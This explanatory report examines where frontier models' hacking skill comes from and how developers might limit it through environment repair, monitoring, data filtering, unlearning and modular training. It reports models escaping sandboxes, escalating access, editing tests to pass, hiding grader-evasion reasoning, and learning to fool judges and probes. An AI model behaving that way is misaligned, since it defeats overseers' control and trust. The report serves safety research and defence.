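Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in cyber skills. Its security researchers, quoted by the blogger harshitrathod (2026), call these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

If that is right, the effect is very large. When the ExploitBench researchers tested Mythos Preview, it reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 V8 flaws with occasional prompts to continue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, reviewed the transcripts and compared Mythos Preview to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. In one case it developed a technique that he and a colleague had dismissed as too complex.

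The AI Security Institute takes a similar view to Anthropic's. After testing GPT-5.5, it described attack skill as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Its evidence was that a second company's model had reached about the same level. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's expert-level CTF tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while their predecessors, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, solved around half. General progress could explain this pattern, but so could both companies having bought similar security environments, and the two explanations can't be distinguished by finished models' scores.

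Even if everything Anthropic says is true, the hacking skill may not have emerged by itself, because standard training may already include tasks very much like hacking. Fixing a memory crash involves much of the same analysis as an attack, yet a developer would reasonably classify it as ordinary coding. Other coding tasks may reward hacking by accident.

This dispute is partly about words. Both sides think that ordinary training produced the skill, but they differ over whether "not explicitly trained" describes it fairly. There is also a factual question about how much of the coding material involves memory errors, crashes and escapes from restricted systems. A developer could test how much those tasks matter by removing them, keeping the rest of the coding work, and checking whether exploit development suffers more than ordinary programming. If it does, the skill comes from a fairly small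 set of examples; otherwise, the case for emergence is much stronger.

Anthropic's wording about Opus 5 leaves the same uncertainty. Quartz writes that the company "deliberately withheld" cyber training, but Anthropic writes in the system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. A company that orders no hacking environments may not have checked its coding environments for tasks that resemble hacking. Anthropic also says it cleaned the training data through "deduplication and classification" but does not explain what it classified or removed.

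Anthropic compares Mythos 5 with Opus 5 throughout the cyber chapter of the Opus 5 card, but never states there that Mythos 5 received training that Opus 5 lacked. The Mythos 5.1 card doesn't state this either. Its description of the training data is almost word for word the same as the Opus 5 card's, and the introduction to its cyber chapter has no disclaimer like the one about Opus 5. The missing disclaimer is only weak evidence of targeted training, since Anthropic had no particular reason to include one for a model it was promoting as its strongest at cyber tasks.

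How to read the table depends on whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on hacking. If it did, that training explains some of the model's lead over Opus 5. If it didn't, neither model had such training, and the lead has another cause. The second case is plausible because Anthropic says it developed Mythos Preview without such training, and that model was already far ahead of every other model on ExploitBench.

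With reminders, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags on ExploitBench, slightly more than the 9.90 that the benchmark's researchers measured for Mythos Preview. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic had raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12. Still, within about four months of the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic had a cheaper model at roughly the same level on this test, again without deliberate cyber training.

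### What else could explain the gap

Model size is the most obvious other explanation for Opus 5's weakness at exploitation. thezvi thinks that leaving out cyber training explains part of the weakness, but suspects that size also matters a lot. On this view, a larger model has the greatest advantage on the most complex tasks, while a smaller one can keep up on everyday work. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. The lower price suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, though companies set prices for many reasons. Anthropic's account of the training doesn't give the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

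However, Opus 5 doesn't look weaker than Fable 5 in general. It scores 162.1 to Fable 5's 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. This is probably the best argument that the absence of cyber training contributed to Opus 5's shortfall on Firefox 147. The argument would be stronger if the index consisted of tasks as long and intricate as exploit development, because an average over easier tests can hide the kind of advantage that thezvi attributes to size.

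The two models may also be less independent than the comparison requires. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, which it did not name. If a Mythos model wrote some of the coding examples, Opus 5 may have picked up habits from a model that is better at hacking, even if none of the examples concerned security. The comparison would then understate how well withholding works for a developer that has no such model to generate its training data.

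Anthropic ran all five tests, designed OSS-Fuzz, and contributed to Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because a modest exploit score supported its decision to give Opus 5 lighter safeguards than Fable 5. There is no sign that it held the model back, and on ExploitBench it used the researchers' own software with small changes. But the only outside evaluation in the card, from the AI Security Institute, showed the smallest difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. An attacker who built better tools around Opus 5 might get more out of it than Anthropic did.

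Most of the exploit evidence concerns browsers and other programs in which memory errors are the main danger. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that success against Chrome does not necessarily carry over to web applications (*Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, 2026).

In a separate ranking, *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), BB Arena tested models on 100 private web applications and programming interfaces without giving them the source code. Opus 5 came first with 22 solved, against 21 each for Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of one means nothing, and BB Arena has an interest in the subject because it sells security environments for training AI. But the result does show that Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, was among the top models on tasks that Anthropic did not choose. The only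 other Anthropic model on the list, the small Haiku 5.5, solved none, which fits the view that general ability matters a great deal.

### What happened after Opus 5

Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, extended the Mythos line's lead. It reached full code execution in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, earned the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, and wrote a working exploit in 245 of the 250 Firefox trials. Anthropic will need a harder version of the Firefox test to measure further progress.

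Opus 5.5 closed the gap three weeks later, when Anthropic released it on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. Anthropic reports that it meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. In his review of Opus 5, thezvi had predicted that staying at Opus size and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long", though it could buy some time.

Opus 5.5 confirms that prediction only if Anthropic left the training out again. Anthropic said in its summary of the Opus 5 results that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, but its summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. If the policy stayed the same, general progress made up for the missing training in about two months. If Anthropic dropped the policy, Opus 5.5 is no evidence of how much skill appears without deliberate training, and its rapid catch-up might even suggest that targeted training is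 powerful.

Opus 5.5 weakens the argument that Opus 5 was behind at exploitation because of its size. Opus 5.5 matches Mythos 5.1 at exploitation, and the shared Opus name suggests, but does not guarantee, that it is about as large as Opus 5. If it is, size alone did not keep Opus 5 behind, although a larger model may still reach that level of skill sooner.

Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, never completed an exploit on ExploitBench, and Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. On 28 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved for* that Sonnet 5's successor, Sonnet 5.5, is the first Sonnet with the stricter cyber limits that Anthropic had kept for its best models. Constantin also reports that Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic coding, the kind of ability that Anthropic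 says led to its other models' hacking skill.

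## Can a model be rewarded for hacking by accident?

Yes, this can happen if the grader checks only the result and the quickest way to get a good result is to exploit a hole in the sandbox, the closed-off computer system where the model works. Training can then reinforce hacking even though nobody assigned a security task. This could help explain how Mythos Preview became so good at hacking even if, as Anthropic says, it was not explicitly trained to hack.

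### How an ordinary task can teach hacking

In May 2026, OpenAI gave a model in training a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked Google Drive, so the model began probing the sandbox's limits, according to Understanding AI. It tried and failed to break into the proxy server, which controlled what it could reach on the internet. Seven weeks later, an agent took full control of that server, and later break-ins included the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

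Training reinforces this kind of probing only if the attempt goes on to earn a reward. Suppose the grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a correct copy, and the model makes 16 attempts. In 15 of them, it reports that it can't reach the files or invents the missing numbers, and scores 0. In the other, it finds a password left in a settings file, fetches the files, completes the spreadsheet and scores 1. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average of 1/16, so the successful attempt counts for +0.94 and each of the others for −0.06. The update makes every action in the successful attempt more likely, including the search for passwords. The next time the model encounters a blocked file, more of its attempts will include such a search, and some of those will succeed too.

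If 12 of the other attempts had solved the task honestly, the average would have been 13/16 and the break-in would have counted for only +0.19. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on tasks the model can't otherwise solve.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. On hard problems, cheating came to outnumber correct answers in all ten training runs. On an easier set, this happened in 60% of runs, and cheating emerged about 70 training steps later on average.

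The coding agents described in *Maco-RL* (2026) cheated by finding the official fix in a project's version history or by copying working code from leftover files. Those files weren't locked, so the agents learned to look for answers, which is very different from learning to break into a system.

### How often did Mythos Preview do it?

Anthropic looked for such behaviour in the training of Mythos Preview. It used an older model, Opus 4.6, to summarise several hundred thousand training episodes, each a single attempt at a task. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. Anthropic reports that in about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions and download data that would let it take a shortcut. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The summarising tool also flagged about 0.2% of episodes in which the model escalated its access inside its own environment,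 for example by reaching a command line from an interface that should have allowed only clicking and typing. The model sometimes did this even when instructed not to.

To turn these rates into counts, one needs the total number of episodes, which Anthropic did not give with them. The number of rewarded escapes is

$$N_{\text{rewarded}} = N \times p \times q$$

where N is the total number of episodes, p is the share with a successful escape, and q is the share of those escapes that earned a reward. Anthropic disclosed p, about 0.01%. A rough extrapolation from public data puts N at 100 million, though it could easily be wrong by a large factor. If every escape earned a reward, so that q is 1, the result is 10,000 rewarded escapes.

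The Opus 5 system card allows a lower guess for N. Anthropic screened 15% of that model's RL transcripts and describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes. If both figures refer to the same review, Opus 5 had about 10 million episodes in all. It is a different model, but the comparison shows how much depends on the guess:

| Behaviour in Mythos Preview's training | Disclosed rate | If there were 10 million episodes | If there were 100 million episodes |
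|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tried to get round network restrictions | 0.05% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Succeeded | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalated its access inside the environment | 0.2% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The disclosed rate is also somewhat uncertain, because 0.01% of a sample of, say, 300,000 episodes is only 30 cases. As for q, Anthropic calls the escapes "a form of reward hacking", which suggests that many of them earned reward. It does not report how many did, or whether it kept the resulting changes to the weights.

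In the escapes that Anthropic describes, the model reached the internet from a sandbox that should have prevented it, and in the escalations it gained extra permissions within the training environment. Calling this "hacking Anthropic" would be an exaggeration, because neither amounts to running code on the company's own systems. In every escape that the reviewers saw, the model used its access only to complete the task.

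### Did the escapes make it a better hacker?

Rewarding a model for escaping makes it more likely to try again, but not necessarily more skilled at hacking. Anthropic's newer models suggest that models with a similar tendency to hack can differ in skill. In monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 got round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, however, Mythos 5 wrote far more working exploits.

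The escape methods may also have been few and simple. Anthropic refers to a single "technique" for the network escapes, the same one Mythos Preview used when testers explicitly asked it to find a way out. If most of the 10,000 successes repeated that technique, the model got a lot of practice at it and little at anything else. The access escalations seem more likely to have taught the model skills, because they were about 20 times as common as the successful escapes and Anthropic's examples include several different methods.

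A rate averaged over all of training also doesn't show whether escapes became more or less common. If all the successful escapes came in the last tenth of training, the rate in that period was 0.1%, ten times the published figure. A rising rate would suggest that rewards were reinforcing the behaviour, while a falling rate would suggest that engineers were fixing the flaws that allowed it or that other training was suppressing it.

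The low overall rate counts somewhat against the theory that these rewards mattered much. In the programming experiment, a rewarded hack that nobody monitored spread until it dominated. Mythos Preview's escapes stayed rare, and Anthropic says this was true even in settings where they could have worked and would have helped. Perhaps few sandboxes had the hole, or Anthropic caught the escapes and withheld the reward. Either way, the model received less reinforcement for escaping than the figure of 10,000 implies.

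The escapes may also have resulted from the model's skill rather than produced it. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that the model's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. The skill could also have come from deliberate training rather than by accident. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) raises the suspicion that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, mainly on the grounds that such attacks suit RL so well. This contradicts Anthropic's account, and the argument shows only that such training would have been easy to set up.

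Accidental rewards probably made Mythos Preview more inclined to look for ways past barriers, and may have taught it some methods. They are a weak explanation for its browser exploits, which depend on corrupting a program's memory in ways that escaping a leaky sandbox would rarely require. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the rates for each phase of training and the share of escapes that earned a reward.

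Anthropic's training-data review for Opus 5 covered thousands of environments but only the final phase of training. Anthropic lists "some instances" in which the model worked around a restriction to reach a tool, credentials or information it should not have had, and others in which it edited or deleted tests to pass, but gives no rate for either. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, also had less accidental cyber training. The clearest problem Anthropic found was unrelated to security. The model gave confident final answers that its own reasoning did not support, mostly in mathematics.

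During internal use, an unfinished version of Opus 5 tried a network workaround similar to the one Mythos Preview had exploited in training. It failed because that sandbox did not have the hole.

### Repairing the environments

The most direct remedy is to close the holes before training, so that the break-in never pays.

Xiaomi's team deleted leftover build files and later versions of each project from its coding environments, and cut off their network access. It then used a "hack agent", a model whose job was to find ways to cheat, to test the environments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, this agent found many ways to cheat that the team had not seen during training. The team fixed these and ran the agent again. Further rounds exposed new weaknesses until the agent could no longer cheat successfully in any environment.

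Some cheating still got through, though confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. That could still mean up to 500 hacks in each training step. The rate isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 0.01%, because Xiaomi counts copying a published fix as well as getting past a barrier. But the remaining hacks do show that a search before training can miss holes. The model also changes during training, and may become better at finding holes than the agent that searched for them.

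This remedy requires an agent that is good at hacking to check the environments, which is an odd requirement for a developer trying to limit hacking skill. The developer would also have to keep that agent's transcripts out of the training data, because they would demonstrate the skill the developer meant to withhold.

### Why penalising detected cases can teach concealment

Developers can also leave a loophole open temporarily and penalise the model when a monitor catches it cheating, but the model can still be rewarded for cheating that the monitor misses.

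Suppose 16 attempts at a task include four obvious break-ins, two disguised ones and ten honest failures. The monitor catches the obvious break-ins and sets their reward to 0, the same as the honest failures, but the disguised ones still earn 1. Training subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each attempt's reward, so each disguised break-in gets +0.875 and every other attempt, including the honest failures, gets −0.125. After many such updates, the model learns to disguise its break-ins, but it may not break in any less often.

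Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor on their programming task. One was a language model that judged the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. Most runs still ended in cheating when a simple penalty was based on either monitor. The model being trained learned to write answers that the judge misread, or to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer flagged it.

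They then simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors tend to miss the same kinds of case, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random mistakes don't. Testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples can therefore make it look much safer than it will be once a model trains against it.

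A second monitor may not help much. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

The right size for the penalty is also unclear. Light penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it better but also taught more evasion when used with the probe. Under the harshest scheme, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

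Wong and colleagues also tried discarding the flagged attempts. Discarding those flagged by the probe stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activity. The model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start, because those attempts kept their reward. Discarding attempts flagged by the judge did not help.

These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, in environments with known loopholes. Penalties can also work well. In a biography-writing task where the model earned extra reward by making up facts, a simple judge-based penalty had no effect, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging, combined with easier tasks, cut the fabrication rate by 86 percentage points. Even so, Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environments carefully.

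Models can also hide things in their written reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a model penalized for what it wrote in its reasoning learned to obscure that reasoning and kept cheating. Anthropic has created some of this risk by accidentally exposing about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function when training Mythos, an error that also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

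If the reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to leave out the parts that lower its reward. Reviewers who rely on transcripts would then undercount the hacks. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score its work, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one case it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. There is no evidence that the exposure error caused this unwritten reasoning, but the published 0.01% could be too low because of it.

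### Restarting the run

Repairs and penalties affect later training, but the updates from earlier break-ins stay in the weights. A developer can't simply subtract those updates, because later training has built on them. Penalising saved examples of the break-in would discourage the behaviour, but it wouldn't give the model the weights it would have had without the break-in.

Going back to a copy of the model saved before the break-ins, and training it again in repaired environments, removes those updates. The developer loses all the training done since that copy was saved, so the size of the loss depends on how quickly it notices the problem. Understanding AI reports that at OpenAI, more than a month passed between a model first reaching the internet and staff realising that anything was wrong.

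A failed run provides examples of cheating that developers can use to detect it in later runs. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the cheating from three of their runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The model neither cheated nor learned to evade the probe. In seven other runs, which presented the training data in a different order, the same probe still suppressed the cheating, but the model learned to evade the probe. They consider repeating a run exactly too expensive for most commercial training.

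### Rewarding the model for admitting failure

In the spreadsheet example, an honest report that the files are out of reach earned the same zero as invented numbers. A developer could give the report a partial reward, say 0.3. This need not make the model lazy. If it has a probability p of solving the task and reports honestly when it fails, its expected reward is

$$p + 0.3(1-p)$$

which is more than the 0.3 it would get for giving up at once, whenever p is above zero. A grader that also penalises long attempts could tip the balance towards giving up early.

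A break-in that earns the full reward still scores higher than an honest report. With 15 honest reports and one successful break-in, the average is 0.34, so the break-in counts for +0.66, instead of +0.94 without the partial reward, and each honest report counts for −0.04. The partial reward helps most before the model has found a way in, when the only alternatives to an honest report are invented numbers and fruitless probing. It makes a first break-in less likely, but it can't replace repairing the hole.

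The grader must also distinguish between a model that met a real obstacle and one that gave up too early. This is easiest when the developer has deliberately made the task impossible. Anthropic already tests its models this way, for example by asking them to forward an email that does not exist. The right response is to go back to the user. Mythos Preview invented workarounds in such tests substantially less often than earlier models did. Developers could also use similar tasks to train models when to stop, as long as they kept a separate set for testing.

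## Can hacking knowledge be filtered out of pretraining or confined to a removable part?

Repairing the RL environments doesn't remove what a model has already learned from text. A developer could remove text about hacking before training begins, or train the model on that text but confine what it learns to a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards.

Filtering and confinement have both worked well in experiments, though the strongest results are in biology and medicine. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to isolate because so much of it is ordinary programming.

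### Filtering whole documents

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because anyone can retrain them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether keeping a dangerous subject out of their training data helps. The study used biology that overlaps with knowledge of biological weapons but is harmless enough for public tests.

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing power, so their filter starts with a keyword search. A language model compiled the keywords from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. About 92% of pages contained fewer than two of these keywords and went straight into the training data. ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then estimated how likely each remaining page was to be about the unwanted subject. It could let through a harmless page,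 such as one on hospital hygiene that used the word "pathogen". The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier for the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models knew much less of the unwanted biology, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

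O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models with adversarial fine-tuning, in this case by training them further on text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that even an attack of ten thousand steps takes only about ten hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, and costs less than $100. The 300 million tokens it uses are about 0.05% of the model's pretraining data. In their own experiments, on models that predict protein sequences, they filtered out viral proteins and then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning. This cost about $80 for the largest model,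 which had 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller ones, so restoring a frontier model would presumably cost more.

The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Finding that text would probably be harder for an attacker trying to undo a biology filter than for one trying to undo a hacking filter. The Cyber-Zero team built its training data from write-ups that contestants had published, and an attacker could do the same.

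### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label each token instead and stop the model from learning to predict the unwanted ones. In the notation for pretraining, the loss on a document becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

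where x_t is the token at position t, x_{<t} is everything before it, and the weight w_t is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the unwanted tokens as context for later ones. In a stricter version, Rathi and Radford also replace them with a blank placeholder, so that the model never sees them.

Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

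The factor of 7,000 measures how much medical learning the filter prevented during pretraining. Restoring the knowledge afterward takes far less training than that factor suggests, because an attacker can train on medical text alone. In a separate test of this attack, known as adversarial fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford found their filter ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

The experiment suggests that a model ignorant of a subject can still learn to recognise the requests it should refuse. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a developer could use filtering and refusal training together.

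Neither project tested hacking. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. A hacking experiment would have the same problem. An unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters would probably fail to exploit a browser, so comparing it with a filtered model of the same size would not show whether filtering removes that ability.

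### Why hacking is harder to filter out

The web contains a lot of security text. *RedSage* (2026) describes a project that collected such text, rather than removing it, to build a language model that specialises in cybersecurity. Its team ran a classifier over FineWeb, a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and found 125 million documents on the subject, containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the corpus.

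If a developer instead used such a classifier to remove the text, and it missed 5%, the model would still be trained on about 4.5 billion tokens of security text. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, the developer would lose about 150 billion tokens of harmless text, more than all the security text in the corpus. Much of the security text is also worth keeping, since it teaches people to protect their systems.

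A better classifier would make fewer of these errors, but it couldn't cleanly separate hacking knowledge from programming knowledge, because the two overlap. A model that understands the unchecked copy in the picture-file example has learned something about C and also how to spot the same mistake in other people's code. If the developer removes every explanation of the mistake, the model will probably write more programs that contain it. Token-level filtering helps little here, because the tokens to filter are the C code itself.

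A perfect filter for security text would still leave in ordinary code, which may also teach hacking. Biology test questions mostly cover specific findings, which either appeared in the model's training data or didn't. Exploit development depends more on working through an unfamiliar program, a skill a model can practise on any code.

A capable agent can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

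Hacking agents usually have a terminal and often a web browser. They can also learn by experiment, since running a program reveals within seconds whether a guess about how it handles memory is wrong, while replacing a missing fact in virology may take a laboratory.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, whose method is described below, answered this objection on the forum LessWrong. They argue that the developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous material in the prompt, and that supplying everything through the prompt costs an attacker more than using a model already trained on it. This is convincing when someone loads thousands of pages of virology, but less so for hacking, where the missing material may be a router manual that any network administrator might load.

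Still, looking things up doesn't fully replace having learned them. The small PrivEsc-LLM model usually failed the Docker scenario even after RL, and web browsing rarely helped gpt-oss with security puzzles. Missing background knowledge can hold back a hacking agent, at least a fairly weak one.

There is little direct evidence about filtering security text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the model's training data, and also trained it to refuse. The report rates Beam's offensive skill on 50 CTF challenges from Irregular as "competent but clearly bounded". It doesn't compare Beam with an unfiltered version, so the filter could have lowered the model's skill by a lot or hardly at all. But a model can evidently become competent at such challenges after training on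 little or none of the most obvious attack material.

### Unlearning, the older alternative

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. Researchers usually use two collections of text: a "forget" set on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set on subjects the model should keep. They then change the model until it does badly on the forget set, while checking that it still does well on the retain set.

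For hacking, many researchers have used the forget set and multiple-choice test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The paper describes collecting the cybersecurity text by searching the code-hosting site GitHub for phrases such as "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail on attacks, and a passage counted as offensive only if it was detailed enough to help someone carry out an attack. That threshold is sensible, but several of the search phrases, including "network sniffing" and "dynamic analysis", also describe what defenders do every day.

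*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that many documents in the collection are copies of GitHub pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the forget sets contain the knowledge that the test covers. In biology, 92.9% of the correct answers shared at least one longer word with the forget set, compared with 46.1% in cybersecurity, where many of the matches were coincidences. A method could therefore remove everything in the cybersecurity set and still leave the model able to answer much of the test.

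Some methods do lower the score. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs. The method reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. However, the method doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the redirection.

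A fall in test scores is also weak evidence that a model has become worse at hacking. Amazon's Nova Premier did clearly better on security questions than the older Nova Pro, but *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) found no matching improvement in carrying out attacks. This suggests that a model may also lose knowledge without becoming worse at attacks.

Methods that do change the weights have a different weakness. They tend to suppress an ability without destroying the structures that produce it, and a little fine-tuning removes the suppression. One of them, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token whenever it reads forget text. In formal terms, it raises the entropy

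$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used MaxEnt to remove topics from a model trained on children's stories. They then fine-tuned it for just 75 steps, on 128 short passages from each removed topic. On a scale where 1 means that the model predicts the topic as well as if nobody had removed it, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

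### How GRAM confines knowledge to a module

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, focused mainly on a method they developed with Anthropic called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. GRAM applies gradient routing during pretraining so that one model can serve people with different permissions.

Large language models are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. In the main experiment, the core block was 6,400 neurons wide and each of the four modules 640. The output of the combined block is

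$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h_in is the input, E_1 is the core block and the other E_i are the modules. Each m_i is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. If only the cybersecurity module is on, the sum has two terms:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + E_{\text{cyber}}(h_{\text{in}})$$

Switching the module off removes the second term from every layer. A developer can switch it off while running the model, or delete the module's weights before releasing the model to the public.

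Deleting the module would achieve little if the core had learned the same things. GRAM therefore controls which weights each batch of text can change. When a batch consists of security papers, the core and the cybersecurity module make the predictions together. The update always changes the module but changes the core only some of the time. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{cyber}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cyber}} - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cyber}}} \ell, \qquad \theta_{\text{core}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{core}} - \eta\, b\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{core}}} \ell$$

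where ℓ is the prediction loss, η is the step size, and b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The core weights here include every shared part of the network. On general text, the core always learns. In a fifth of those batches, the main experiment also switched on and trained a randomly chosen module, which teaches the core to work well with or without one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. But the main experiment set p to 0.5, so it also updated those weights on about half of the restricted batches.

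### Measuring removal in training time

It is hard to tell from a prediction loss alone how much a model has lost. Roland and colleagues convert it into an amount of training. They take an ordinary model that learns from all the text, record how its loss on a subject falls, and fit a curve to the measurements:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where s is the number of training steps and A, s_0 and α come from the fit. Turning the formula round gives the step at which the ordinary model reached any particular loss:

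$$s(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio is the training step that matches the tested model's final loss, divided by the step that matches the ordinary model's. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary one.

Suppose that α is 0.07 and s_0 is zero. The ordinary model finishes with a loss of 3.00 on security papers, and a model with its cybersecurity module switched off finishes with 3.11. Then

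$$\text{compute ratio} = \left(\frac{3.00}{3.11}\right)^{1/0.07} \approx 0.60$$

The restricted model predicts security papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. These made-up numbers illustrate how sensitive the measure is. A loss gap of 0.11 means the restricted model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. A compute ratio of 0.60 can therefore describe a model that has most of the knowledge it would have had without the restriction.

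The children's stories provided the cleanest test because every story has a topic label. The team treated four of the 48 topics as restricted. One prompt was the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

The table gives average compute ratios for this experiment. Filtering means training separate models without the restricted topics. The two branching methods, explained below, add a topic later by fine-tuning.

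| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was meant to match filtering and did so almost exactly. It produced five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs.

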